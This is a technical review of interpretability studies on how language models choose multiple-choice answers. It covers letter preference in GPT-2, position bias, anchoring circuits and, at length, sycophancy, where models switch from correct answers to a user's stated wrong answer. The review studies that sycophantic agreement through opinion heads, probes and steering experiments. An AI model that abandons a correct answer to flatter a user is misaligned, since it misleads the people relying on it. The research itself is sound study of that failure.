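Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, extended the work to smaller open models, including Olmo 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one task that needs almost no knowledge, the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers four lettered colours. They put the right answer under different letters in two runs and patched the last position's activation from one run into the other, layer by layer. In Olmo, the answer switched at layer 24, and a single attention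 head accounted for most of this effect. Later heads increased the gap between the chosen letter's score and the others, while the MLP blocks mostly raised the scores of all four letters together.

When the options had the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the labels in the prompt only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also switched late. These models seem to handle unfamiliar labels partly through familiar ones.

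Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested saved versions of the Olmo base model from different points in training. Accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. At first the right letter led by only a small margin, which grew with further training. So the base model had learned symbol binding before any instruction tuning.

It is less clear where a model computes which option is correct. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. They found attention heads that attended to "1945" because its tokens carried features labelled "correct answer". Weakening those features on "1945" and adding them to another option changed the letter the model chose. This evidence comes from one prompt, and they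 could not fully trace how the features arise.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this cannot be the whole mechanism. If the question comes after the options, the options' tokens cannot encode which option is correct, because the model has not yet processed the question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still scored 91.8% on a set of science questions in that layout, compared with 98.6% in the usual one. Nearly the same heads contributed directly to the correct letter in both layouts, although, as the post acknowledges, they could receive their information by different routes. The result does show that the model can compare the question with the options after processing both.

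### GPT-2's preference for "A"

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, traced a preference for the letter A to particular components in GPT-2, a family of base models from 2019 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used five datasets and kept only test questions whose right answer was not A. GPT-2 Large still answered A on at least 97.6% of the questions in every dataset. The preference persisted when the questions and options were random strings.

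Li and Gao applied the logit lens to each component's output at the last position and compared the scores for A and the correct letter. Several late MLP blocks favoured A, as did some attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, for example, head 1 in layer 8 and head 8 in layer 10 attended more to the "A" in the prompt than to the correct letter.

They then traced the MLP effect to single value vectors, the vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Large, vector 1541 in layer 34 most strongly promotes tokens such as "A" and "An". A vector in GPT-2 Small promotes "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It", all of which could start an ordinary sentence after "Answer:". Some of GPT-2's "A" answers may therefore be the English article rather than an option label.

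They then edited the vectors:

v′ = v − u_A + 8u_other.

Here u_A is the unembedding direction for A, and u_other is the direction for B, C, D or E. The test used questions that GPT-2 Large had wrongly answered with A, so its accuracy started at zero. After the edit to vector 1541, the model scored between 96.7% and 100% on held-out questions.

These scores are poor evidence that GPT-2 already encoded the right answers. The right answer was never A in the test, so any edit that suppressed A could raise the score. But making the same edit on every question can't single out the right letter among the rest. Near-perfect scores on questions with four or five options therefore suggest that the edit added each question's own right letter, which would give the model the answer. With two solved examples in the prompt and no edit, the four GPT-2 models averaged only 33% to 47%. Li and Gao also swapped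 a head's attention between A and the right letter, which again requires knowing the answer beforehand. In GPT-2 Medium, this swap worked on more than 90% of questions from one dataset but on fewer than 28% from each of the others.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that in a weak base model, a few MLP vectors can push towards a default letter, and little else competes with them. An instruction-tuned model that can do symbol binding has a strong competing signal. Similar vectors might still decide its answer when the options score almost equally, but experiments on GPT-2 cannot show that. Wiegreffe and colleagues did find an early lean towards A at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had mostly gone by layer 22 on the questions it answered correctly.

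### The causal mask and position encoding

Some of the preference may come from architectural features such as the causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that stacking attention layers under this mask gives the earliest tokens more and more influence. For example, if each of three tokens attends equally to itself and every earlier token, the third token draws a third of its content from each token after one layer. After two layers, it draws 11/18 from the first token, 5/18 from the second and 2/18 from itself, because the second token already contained some of the first.

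Position encoding, which gives the model information about token order, can partly offset the effect of the mask. Wu and colleagues show this for the common relative encodings, which favour nearby tokens. Their proof covers attention alone and predicts that in a deep enough network the first token would have all the influence, which does not happen in real models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the residual stream, which carries each token's own content forward. This theory often predicts strong influence at both ends of a prompt and less in the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, it reduced the average error in predicting each token's influence by about 85% compared with attention alone.

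Neither theory predicts a preferred letter. The earliest tokens in a chat prompt usually belong to the system message, not to option (A). Llama and Qwen3 models both use a causal mask but favoured different letters when writing questions, so the mask alone cannot determine which letter a model prefers.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested whether the causal mask explains a related problem. They gave 21 models reading passages with multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy fell by 14.7 points on average when the passage came after the options. The drop was nearly the same in base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning is unlikely to be the cause. Models that read in both directions showed almost no drop, although they also differ from the other models in size and training.

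Their interventions are stronger evidence. With the passage first, blocking attention from the options to the passage cut accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. With the passage last, replacing the options' activations with those from the passage-first run raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. The attention mask therefore causes much of this order effect.

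The fall also varied with the position of the right answer, from 22.4 points when it was (A) to 9.9 when it was (D). Ok and Lee suggest that later options are affected less because they are closer to the passage. But a general shift towards answering (D) in the passage-last layout would produce the same pattern, so this result does not show that the mask causes letter preference.

### Telling a biased component from a working one

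A head that raises the logit of A whenever a model wrongly answers A may be a correct-letter head passing on a selection made in earlier layers. In that case, removing it would also lower accuracy on questions where A is right. Lieberum and colleagues found several heads in Chinchilla that always attend to the same letter, and point out that these heads could together produce the right answer. Many of the MLP blocks they found also specialise, and strongly raise the logits of one or two letters when those letters are correct.

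Researchers therefore need to know what a component does when the model answers correctly before they call it biased. When the options rotate, a correct-letter head should follow the correct option, whereas a component that causes a preference for A should keep pushing towards A. Removing the component that causes the preference should reduce the skew without lowering average accuracy across the rotations. None of these studies tested this on an instruction-tuned model. Ok, Park and Lee changed only the output scores, and Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only questions that the model had answered correctly.

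## Anchoring on an irrelevant number

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), a wheel stopped at 10 or 65, and people estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six open models with anchoring questions and found mostly similar effects, though their size varied widely between models. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that simple remedies, such as telling GPT-4 to ignore the anchoring hint, did not reliably help.

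*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie et al., 2025) describes two explanations of anchoring in people. The older one is that people start from the anchor and don't adjust far enough. The other is that considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and people then base their estimates on those facts. Warnings and incentives don't reliably reduce anchoring, which counts against the first explanation. Similarly, in a language model, the anchor might compete with an estimate that the model has already retrieved, or it might change what the model retrieves.

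Psychologists measure the strength of anchoring by dividing the difference between two groups' median estimates by the difference between their anchors. This index is usually 0.4 to 0.6 in people. Huang and colleagues found average values from 0.28 to 0.62 in 11 models, using questions that first ask whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor. A model could reasonably take such a question as a hint that the anchor is near the truth. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also changed its answers markedly on 29% of the questions that followed an unrelated number, which gives no such hint.

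### From estimates to lettered options

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the internal pathways behind this effect. They took 100 estimation questions from a collection of anchoring experiments on people. Each question has a known answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. They gave each question nine lettered options: the known answer, both anchors and some values in between. For one question, the answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49.

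A sentence about a slot machine comes before the question and contains one of the anchors. The matched control prompt replaces the number with a string of Xs that is the same length in tokens. Both prompts mention the slot machine, so the odd sentence alone cannot explain a difference in results between them.

Anchoring depended on the number of options. With nine options, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered its estimate after the low anchor and raised it after the high one on 66% of the questions. With two options, it did so on only 2%, and the high anchor lowered its estimates on average.

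Owusu and colleagues averaged the behavioural results over 20 random orders of the options to reduce the effect of any preference for a letter or position. They used only four rotations for the mechanistic analysis, which gave 400 prompt pairs per anchor. Four rotations are too few for each option to appear under all nine letters, but the anchored prompt and its control use the same order, so a fixed letter preference largely cancels out. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

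### Checking the metric before using it

Owusu and colleagues measure behaviour by the shift in expected value. The expected value is the average of the nine options, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. To calculate the shift, they subtract the control value from the anchored value and divide by the range of the options. The options for the 27-day item span 34 days, so a shift of +0.2 would raise the expected answer by almost 7 days.

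To score internal components, they needed a simpler quantity:

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

Δm = m_anchored − m_control

A negative Δm means the anchor's option has gained on the correct one. However, a number that distracted the model could also lower m, by making the model less sure of the right answer. Distraction would not lower the expected value after low anchors and raise it after high ones. Owusu and colleagues therefore checked, question by question, whether a larger fall in m went with a larger shift towards the anchor. The table gives the low-anchor result first in each cell.

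| Model | Shift in expected value | Mean Δm | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 / +0.134 | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 / +0.202 | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.29 / 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 / +0.042 | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 / +0.023 | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.34 / 0.18 |

All the averages have the expected sign, but their sizes differ greatly. A Δm of −7.10 multiplies the ratio of the anchor option's probability to the correct option's by about 1,200, while a Δm of −0.31 multiplies it by about 1.4.

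The check is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with high anchors, where the correlation is 0.18. The model's expected value rose on only 65 of the 100 questions, and the average shift would be less than a day on the 27-day item. Yet the high anchor moved about 16% of the model's probability between options, compared with about 10% in the base model. Much of the number's effect on the tuned model was therefore something other than a pull towards the anchor, and a circuit that explains m may explain little of the model's anchoring.

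### Scoring components and the connections between them

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching an activation by multiplying the activation's change between two runs by a gradient. Researchers can apply it to whole components (nodes), such as attention heads and MLP blocks, or to the connections between them (edges).

Because all components add to the same residual stream, one can single out the part of a component's input that came from a particular earlier component. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

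score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (gradient of the metric at v's input).

A head can therefore get a high score for what it passes to one later MLP block and a low score for everything else it does. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one would be slow. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) showed how to score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass.

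The estimates are rough. When Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching in a small model, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimated effects tended to be about twice as large as the measured ones. Even so, the method was better overall than a slower, patching-based one at recovering circuits that researchers had mapped by hand.

One cause of error is a gradient of zero. Suppose a component's activation is 0 in the anchored run and 3 in the control run, and m rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then levels off. The true effect is 1, but the curve is flat at 3, so the gradient there and the estimate are both 0.

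Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two runs. In the example, the average over five evenly spaced points is 0.2, which gives an estimate of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Using more points brings the estimate closer to 1. In practice, researchers blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions and compute the gradients for each blend.

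### How much of the effect the circuits recover

A high score doesn't show that a set of edges accounts for the effect, so Owusu and colleagues tested the sets directly. They ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked edges as they were, and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

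Here m(full) is the control value, and m(empty) is the value when nothing keeps its control activation. This is the same recovery score as before, applied to a set of edges, and it tests whether the circuit is necessary for the bias. Owusu and colleagues don't report the reverse test, which would put only the circuit's anchored activations into the control run.

Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, proposed summarising it by the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of edges kept. Owusu and colleagues computed this area from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100%, after cutting off values below 0 and above 1. These are the results for high anchors:

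| Scoring method | Qwen base | Qwen Instruct | Llama base | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.490 | 0.455 | 0.671 | 0.459 |
| Edges | 0.923 | 0.844 | 0.946 | 0.910 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.657 | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.602 |
| Edges, integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.971 | 0.953 |

Edges did better than nodes in every comparison, including those for low anchors. Owusu and colleagues conclude that anchoring is easier to understand through pathways than through isolated "biased" components. They may be right, but the gap is weak evidence for this, because Mueller and colleagues found that node circuits also do poorly on tasks such as arithmetic, probably because including a node means including all its outgoing edges. A node circuit therefore cannot be as small as an edge circuit, whatever the task.

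The area also depends little on small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges can contribute at most 0.05 to the total. A ranking that recovered nothing with 5% of the edges but everything from 10% onwards would still score 0.925. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with low anchors, the best method scored 0.915, but 5% of the edges recovered only 41% of the gap. With high anchors in the same model, however, 5% of the edges recovered 86%, while random sets of that size recovered essentially nothing.

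### From low anchors to high ones, and from base to tuned models

If low and high anchors act through the same pathways, a circuit found with one should work for the other. In each model, the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits each contained 5% of the model's edges. They shared about two thirds of those edges, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 5%. The scores were also spread across the layers in almost the same way for both anchors.

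The circuits transferred well by the area measure. Circuits found with one anchor and tested on the other scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while random edges scored about 0.25 to 0.33.

At 5% of the edges, the transfer was less even. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found with low anchors recovered 46% of the gap for high anchors. The circuit found with high anchors recovered 174% of the gap for low anchors, so the patched model favoured the right answer over the anchor more strongly than in the control run. Owusu and colleagues report an average of 0.73 for this pair, but this counts the 174% as 100%. An overshoot is also a failure to reproduce the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues propose a second measure that would penalise overshoots, the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. They suggest using it to explain the full algorithm behind a model's behaviour, including undesirable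 behaviour.

Circuits transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models. The overlap was only slightly smaller, at 64% to 66% of the edges, but some of the small circuits performed much worse. With low anchors, the base Qwen model's own top 5% of edges recovered 92% of the gap in that model, while the tuned model's top 5% recovered 29%. The base model's edges overshot to 186% in the tuned model. In tuned Llama with low anchors, recovery fell from an already poor 41% to 17% when the edges came from the base model. Transfer was better with high anchors, where transferred circuits recovered between 57% and 110%.

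These results support Hanna and colleagues' warning that checking for shared edges cannot replace testing faithfulness. They also mean that a fix designed on a base model may fail after post-training, because post-training can change which pathways matter most even if the effect stays in roughly the same layers.

### Early layers or later ones

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to study anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the four models that Owusu and colleagues later tested. They added noise to the embeddings of selected tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question. They then restored the original activations one place at a time and measured how close the model's output came to the original.

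Restoring the anchor's tokens helped only before the middle layers, and generally less than restoring the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect, but they patched only ten questions, and just four of those used an unrelated number.

Restoring a token in their design also shows how much the output depended on that token in any way, rather than how strongly the anchor pulled the output towards it, because the original run already contained the anchor. One would expect the anchor's own position to matter mainly in early layers, since attention heads copy information from there to later positions. The effect at the anchor's position could therefore fade even if later layers did much of the processing at other positions.

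Owusu and colleagues added up the edge scores by the layer in which each edge starts. In both Llama models, the scores were concentrated in the earlier layers and fell sharply after the middle, which fits the result from Huang and colleagues. In both Qwen models, they were concentrated in the middle and later layers, so the concentration in earlier layers doesn't hold for models in general.

Connections between attention heads make up about 95% of all edges but only 68% to 80% of the top 5%. Most of the other top edges link attention heads and MLP blocks. The MLP blocks may therefore process the number or retrieve facts for the estimate, but their place in the circuit is not enough to tell which.

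### What the pathways might carry

The circuits could be carrying at least three signals. One is the size of the number, which would make larger answers seem more plausible after 49 than after 15. Another is an exact match between the anchor and an answer option. The anchor is always one of the nine options, so a model could raise the score of "49 days" just because "49" appeared earlier. The third is the presence of any number, since the control prompt has Xs instead. Good transfer between low and high anchors is compatible with all three.

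It is also unclear how specific the circuits are to anchoring. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used integrated gradients to find node circuits for six tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Edge circuits may be more specific, but Owusu and colleagues compared theirs only with random edges. Comparing them with a circuit from ordinary multiple-choice questions would be a harder test, because some of the edges that affect m may only help the model turn a value into an answer letter.

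Every anchor also appears in the same kind of slot-machine sentence. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that different sentence templates for one grammar task activated different circuits in GPT-2 small, in some cases with almost no edges in common. An anchor in a price tag or a phone notification might therefore activate a different circuit.

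Some of these possibilities are easy to separate. Comparing the low-anchor prompt directly with the high-anchor prompt would cancel out anything that depends only on a number being present. Leaving the anchor's exact value out of the options would show whether estimates still shift towards it when no option matches it.

To identify the signal itself, researchers would need to change its content. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. If a model is working out 17 + 25 and researchers replace only its "carry the one" signal with the corresponding signal from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports that replacing a signal for a number's identity changed the digits the model wrote next. For anchoring, researchers could replace the suspected signal for 15 with the one for 49 and leave both numbers out of the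 options. If the signal represents size, the model should shift towards the larger answers.

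## Agreeing with a user's wrong answer

A user's stated opinion can pull a model's choice towards it, much as an anchor does. Researchers have traced this effect further than anchoring, to individual attention heads. They usually test for sycophantic agreement by taking questions that a model answers correctly on its own and counting how often it switches to a wrong answer that the user endorses.

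Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions on science, medicine and engineering and removed those that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not answer reliably. They then presented each of the three wrong options as the user's opinion. At least one wrong option changed the model's answer on 32.8% of the remaining questions. They searched for mechanisms using only these questions, each with the wrong option that influenced the model most, so the model agrees with the user on 100% of the items before any intervention.

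Rates from other studies are hard to compare with this one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time on average. But that average includes questions the models get wrong even without seeing the user's opinion, and a model guessing at random would match the user on a quarter of them. Rates also depend on where the opinion appears in the prompt. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving a false claim from the start of the prompt to the end made all five tested models more sycophantic, by up to 9.9 percentage points.

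### Three runs that separate the opinion from the answer

A high patching score doesn't distinguish a head that carries the opinion from one that writes out whichever letter the model has settled on. Chen and colleagues separate the two with three runs of each question:

- The **plain run** contains only the question. The model answers (D), helium.
- The **opinion run** adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The model answers (B), hydrogen.
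- The **label-swapped run** contains no opinion. Helium and hydrogen keep their places in the list but trade letters, so the model correctly answers (B), which is now helium.

The model answers (B) in both the opinion run and the label-swapped run. If a head retrieves the answer, replacing its output with its output from the plain run should push the model back towards (D) in both runs. If the head carries the opinion, the replacement should do this only in the opinion run, because the label-swapped run contains no opinion.

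Chen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the opinion run, it began to rise around layer 12. So information that favours the user's answer reaches the last position about five layers before the model retrieves any answer. The logit lens doesn't detect this information. It shows all four letters near 25% through layer 16 in both the plain and opinion runs. Chen and colleagues call the early step "opinion registration" and the later one "answer retrieval".

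They then patched each head separately. Among heads from layer 17 onwards, the effects in the two runs were strongly correlated (r = 0.85), as expected of heads that retrieve any answer. Among earlier heads, the correlation was only 0.26. This is partly inevitable, since early heads have almost no effect on the label-swapped run. But a few of them still have a large effect on the opinion run, which is more informative than the low correlation. Chen and colleagues call these few opinion heads.

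Probes on the strongest heads support this division. A probe on the output of opinion heads can predict which answer the user named, so these heads are unlikely to encode only that the user has an opinion. The probe does poorly at predicting the correct answer. A probe on the output of answer-retrieval heads can predict the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

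In the helium example, the retrieval heads carry hydrogen in the opinion run, which suggests that the opinion changes what the model retrieves. If the model retrieved helium as usual and a separate signal outweighed it near the end, these heads should still carry helium.

### Removing the opinion signal

To test how far the agreement depends on the opinion heads, Chen and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs in the opinion run with those from the plain run, adding one head at a time. In Llama, patching four of the 1,024 heads reduced sycophantic agreement from 100% to 13.5% on the selected questions. Patching more heads had little further effect.

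Zeroing a head is closer to a practical repair than patching, because it doesn't require a second run without the opinion. The last two columns of the table show the largest gain and the largest loss, in percentage points, from zeroing a single opinion head.

| Model | Last layer before retrieval | Agreement left after patching | Largest gain in accuracy with the opinion | Largest loss in accuracy without it |
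|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 17 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 27 | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 | 5.3 |

More heads carry the opinion in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama, and no single head matters as much. The loss of plain accuracy is similar in all three models. Because every opinion tested is wrong, the experiments don't show whether a model without its opinion heads could still use a correct hint. The patches come only from the plain run, so they show that the heads are necessary for the agreement but not that the heads are sufficient.

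In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) found no such small target in a larger model. They told MedGemma-27B that most of its colleagues favoured a wrong answer, which flipped its answers to 135 of 1,273 medical questions. Removing the sparse autoencoder features that changed most between prompts with and without this hint corrected none of the flips. Subtracting the average difference in activations from the whole residual stream at layer 29 corrected 21.9%, and the model kept 91.2% of its correct answers on prompts without the hint. They conclude that the bias is widely distributed, but they did not patch individual heads, and a few heads can write a signal that an autoencoder splits across many features.

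### What the opinion heads carry

To test whether the opinion heads simply copy the letter "B" from the user's sentence, Chen and colleagues changed how the user states the opinion. In one version, the user calls the answer "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" without naming hydrogen or its letter. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same as in the original format, and the effects of all the early heads correlated at 0.86 between the two formats.

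The heads also matter on questions without answer options. Chen and colleagues tested free-form trivia questions where the user suggested a plausible wrong answer, and again eight of the top ten heads were the same (r = 0.85). Eight of the top ten also matched in a two-turn conversation where the user rejected the model's correct answer and proposed another (r = 0.73). None of the top ten qualified as an induction head, a common type of head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

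So the heads respond to what the opinion refers to, but they could carry either an early form of the answer itself or only a pointer that later layers use to look up the user's preferred answer. Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by moving head outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one. A representation of "hydrogen" should make hydrogen more likely in any prompt, whereas a pointer should lose its meaning outside its own prompt. Moving an opinion head's output raised the probability of the first question's answer only about a fifth as much as moving a retrieval head's output did.

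Chen and colleagues take this as support for the pointer. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because retrieval heads sit closer to the output and write in a form that the model can turn directly into words. They would probably have the larger effect even if opinion heads did carry the answer. A fairer comparison would use early heads known to carry an answer's content.

### Pushback that names no answer

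When the user challenged an answer without suggesting another ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were opinion heads. The correlation with the original format fell to 0.27. Some of the other heads had the opposite effect when the user named an answer. Several of them encoded the model's original correct answer in the second turn. Replacing their outputs also helped restore that answer, so Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it.

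This pattern also appeared in Mistral. Gemma changed its answer on only 0.8% of the questions, which left too few examples (12) to analyse. A repair aimed at opinion heads may therefore do little to stop a model from abandoning a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", even though a user's opinion can lead it to abandon the same answer.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied this kind of pushback in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes to tell conversations in which the model gave way from those in which it held firm. In Gemma, the probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on MLP outputs. The examples include the model's second reply, which often opens with an apology when the model gives way, so the probes may partly be detecting the apology.

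The probes' directions were much less useful for steering. Pushing MLP outputs away from the sycophantic side slightly increased how often Gemma gave way to the user, from 40.7% to 43.9%. Steering a small set of middle-layer attention heads lowered Gemma's rate to 34.4% and Llama's from 51.7% to 25.0%. Pushing Llama's heads in a random direction also lowered its rate to 42.7%, so about a third of Llama's improvement may not depend on the probes' directions. On MMLU questions, which Genadi and colleagues had not used to find the directions, steering the heads lowered the rates by 5 to 8 points.

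### The late-layer account

A year before the work on opinion heads, Wang and colleagues had placed the effect in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They applied the logit lens at each layer and scored every option x by

score(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min),

where l is a letter's logit. The leading letter scores 1 and the weakest 0. When the prompt contained an opinion, the user's letter pulled clearly ahead at around layer 19. The full output distributions for prompts with and without the opinion diverged sharply a few layers later, from about layer 23. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in representation, and conclude that the opinion overrides learned knowledge.

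The measurements agree with those of Chen and colleagues, who also see the letters separate in the logit lens after layer 16. Both of Wang's measures pass through the unembedding matrix, so neither could detect an opinion signal at layer 12 that doesn't yet point to a letter.

The results that Wang and colleagues report are closer to redirected retrieval than to a late override. An override suggests that the model first settles on helium and then abandons it, but in their curves the correct answer never gains a strong lead when the prompt contains an opinion. They note that the opinion seems to prevent this preference from forming. The late layers are therefore a poor place to look for the origin of the bias, although it becomes visible there.

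Wang and colleagues ran a causal test, but only at layer 32, the model's last layer. Replacing the state there with the one from the plain prompt reduced sycophancy by 36%. The model computes its answer from that final state alone, so replacing it would reduce sycophancy wherever the bias arose.

Studies also differ in where they put the opinion in the prompt. Wang and colleagues put it before the question, so the model can take it into account while reading the options. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) put a hint, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B", after the options of medical questions. They found that the model followed the hint more often when the person was more senior. With the physician's hint, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on questions it had answered correctly fell to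 15%.

In contrast, Wang and colleagues found that users' claims about their own expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 points within any one model. The two studies differ in subject, grammatical person and position of the opinion, and neither shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

### Whether the correct answer is erased

Joswin and colleagues argue that the hint erases the correct answer from the network rather than just overriding it. They trained probes to predict the correct letter on runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with a hint. On questions where the physician's hint flipped Gemma-2-9B-it's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

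A probe trained this way cannot show that the correct answer has been erased from the activations. In the training runs, the correct letter is also the letter the model is about to output, so the probe may learn to predict that output. Such a probe would fail on nearly all the flipped questions, where the output is wrong by definition, even if the correct answer were still present elsewhere in the activations. A better test would train the probe on runs with a hint, where the output and the correct answer differ.

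One of their examples is also evidence against complete erasure. Asked about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma reasoned correctly that the urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the hinted option, which said the bicarbonate was high. Gemma could still use the medical knowledge in its reasoning, but matched it to the wrong option.

### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

The opposite claim is that the model detects the error and agrees anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared two tasks in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?". In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls the contrast between false and true statements "lying", but uses the word only for an internal signal and makes no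 claim about intent.

For each task, Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changed between the right and the wrong answer. The same heads tended to rank highly in both tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 were shared, and across the twelve models the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task went from 69% to 70%.

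Unlike the opinion heads, these heads reduce agreement, since removing them makes the model agree more. Pandey's comparison explains the difference, because both versions of the sycophancy prompt contain an opinion. A head that carries any opinion to the last position may therefore change little between them, but a head that responds to whether the opinion is right will change a lot.

The results vary a great deal between models:

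- In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, whereas in Gemma-2-2B it raised agreement by 53. Qwen's accuracy on the true-or-false task stayed at 50%, which is what guessing would give, so that figure can't show that its knowledge survived.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, 21 of the top 32 heads were shared when Pandey ranked them by changes in output. Ranking them by patching, which measures their effect on the answer, left only 3 of 15.
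- In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect on agreement, although removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream did. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in the larger model.

Removing these heads didn't make Gemma less accurate at telling true statements from false ones, though it should have if they were how the model detects false statements. Other heads may be able to do the same work, or the signal may matter mainly for responding to a user. Either way, the unchanged accuracy is weak support for the view that one circuit detects errors in both tasks.

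Pandey also looked for a layer at which the model switches from the correct answer to the user's. At each layer, Pandey used the logit lens to compare prompts where the model resisted the user with prompts where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked in the later middle layers at more than twice its final size. Llama-3.1-70B had no such peak. The gap alone doesn't show that Gemma first favoured the correct answer on the prompts where it later agreed, because the peak could come entirely from the prompts where it resisted.

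### From a decodable answer to a known one

Probes trained to detect falsehood in general do poorly on sycophantic answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations for five kinds of true and false statements, from definitions to ethics. They measured the probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to please a user.

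A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including sycophantic answers, did well on each kind, so the activations contain a direction that separates true from false answers across these settings. But steering along this general direction made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers, whereas steering along directions specific to one kind of statement helped. Ying and colleagues conclude that the general direction may play no causal part in making the model's answers truthful.

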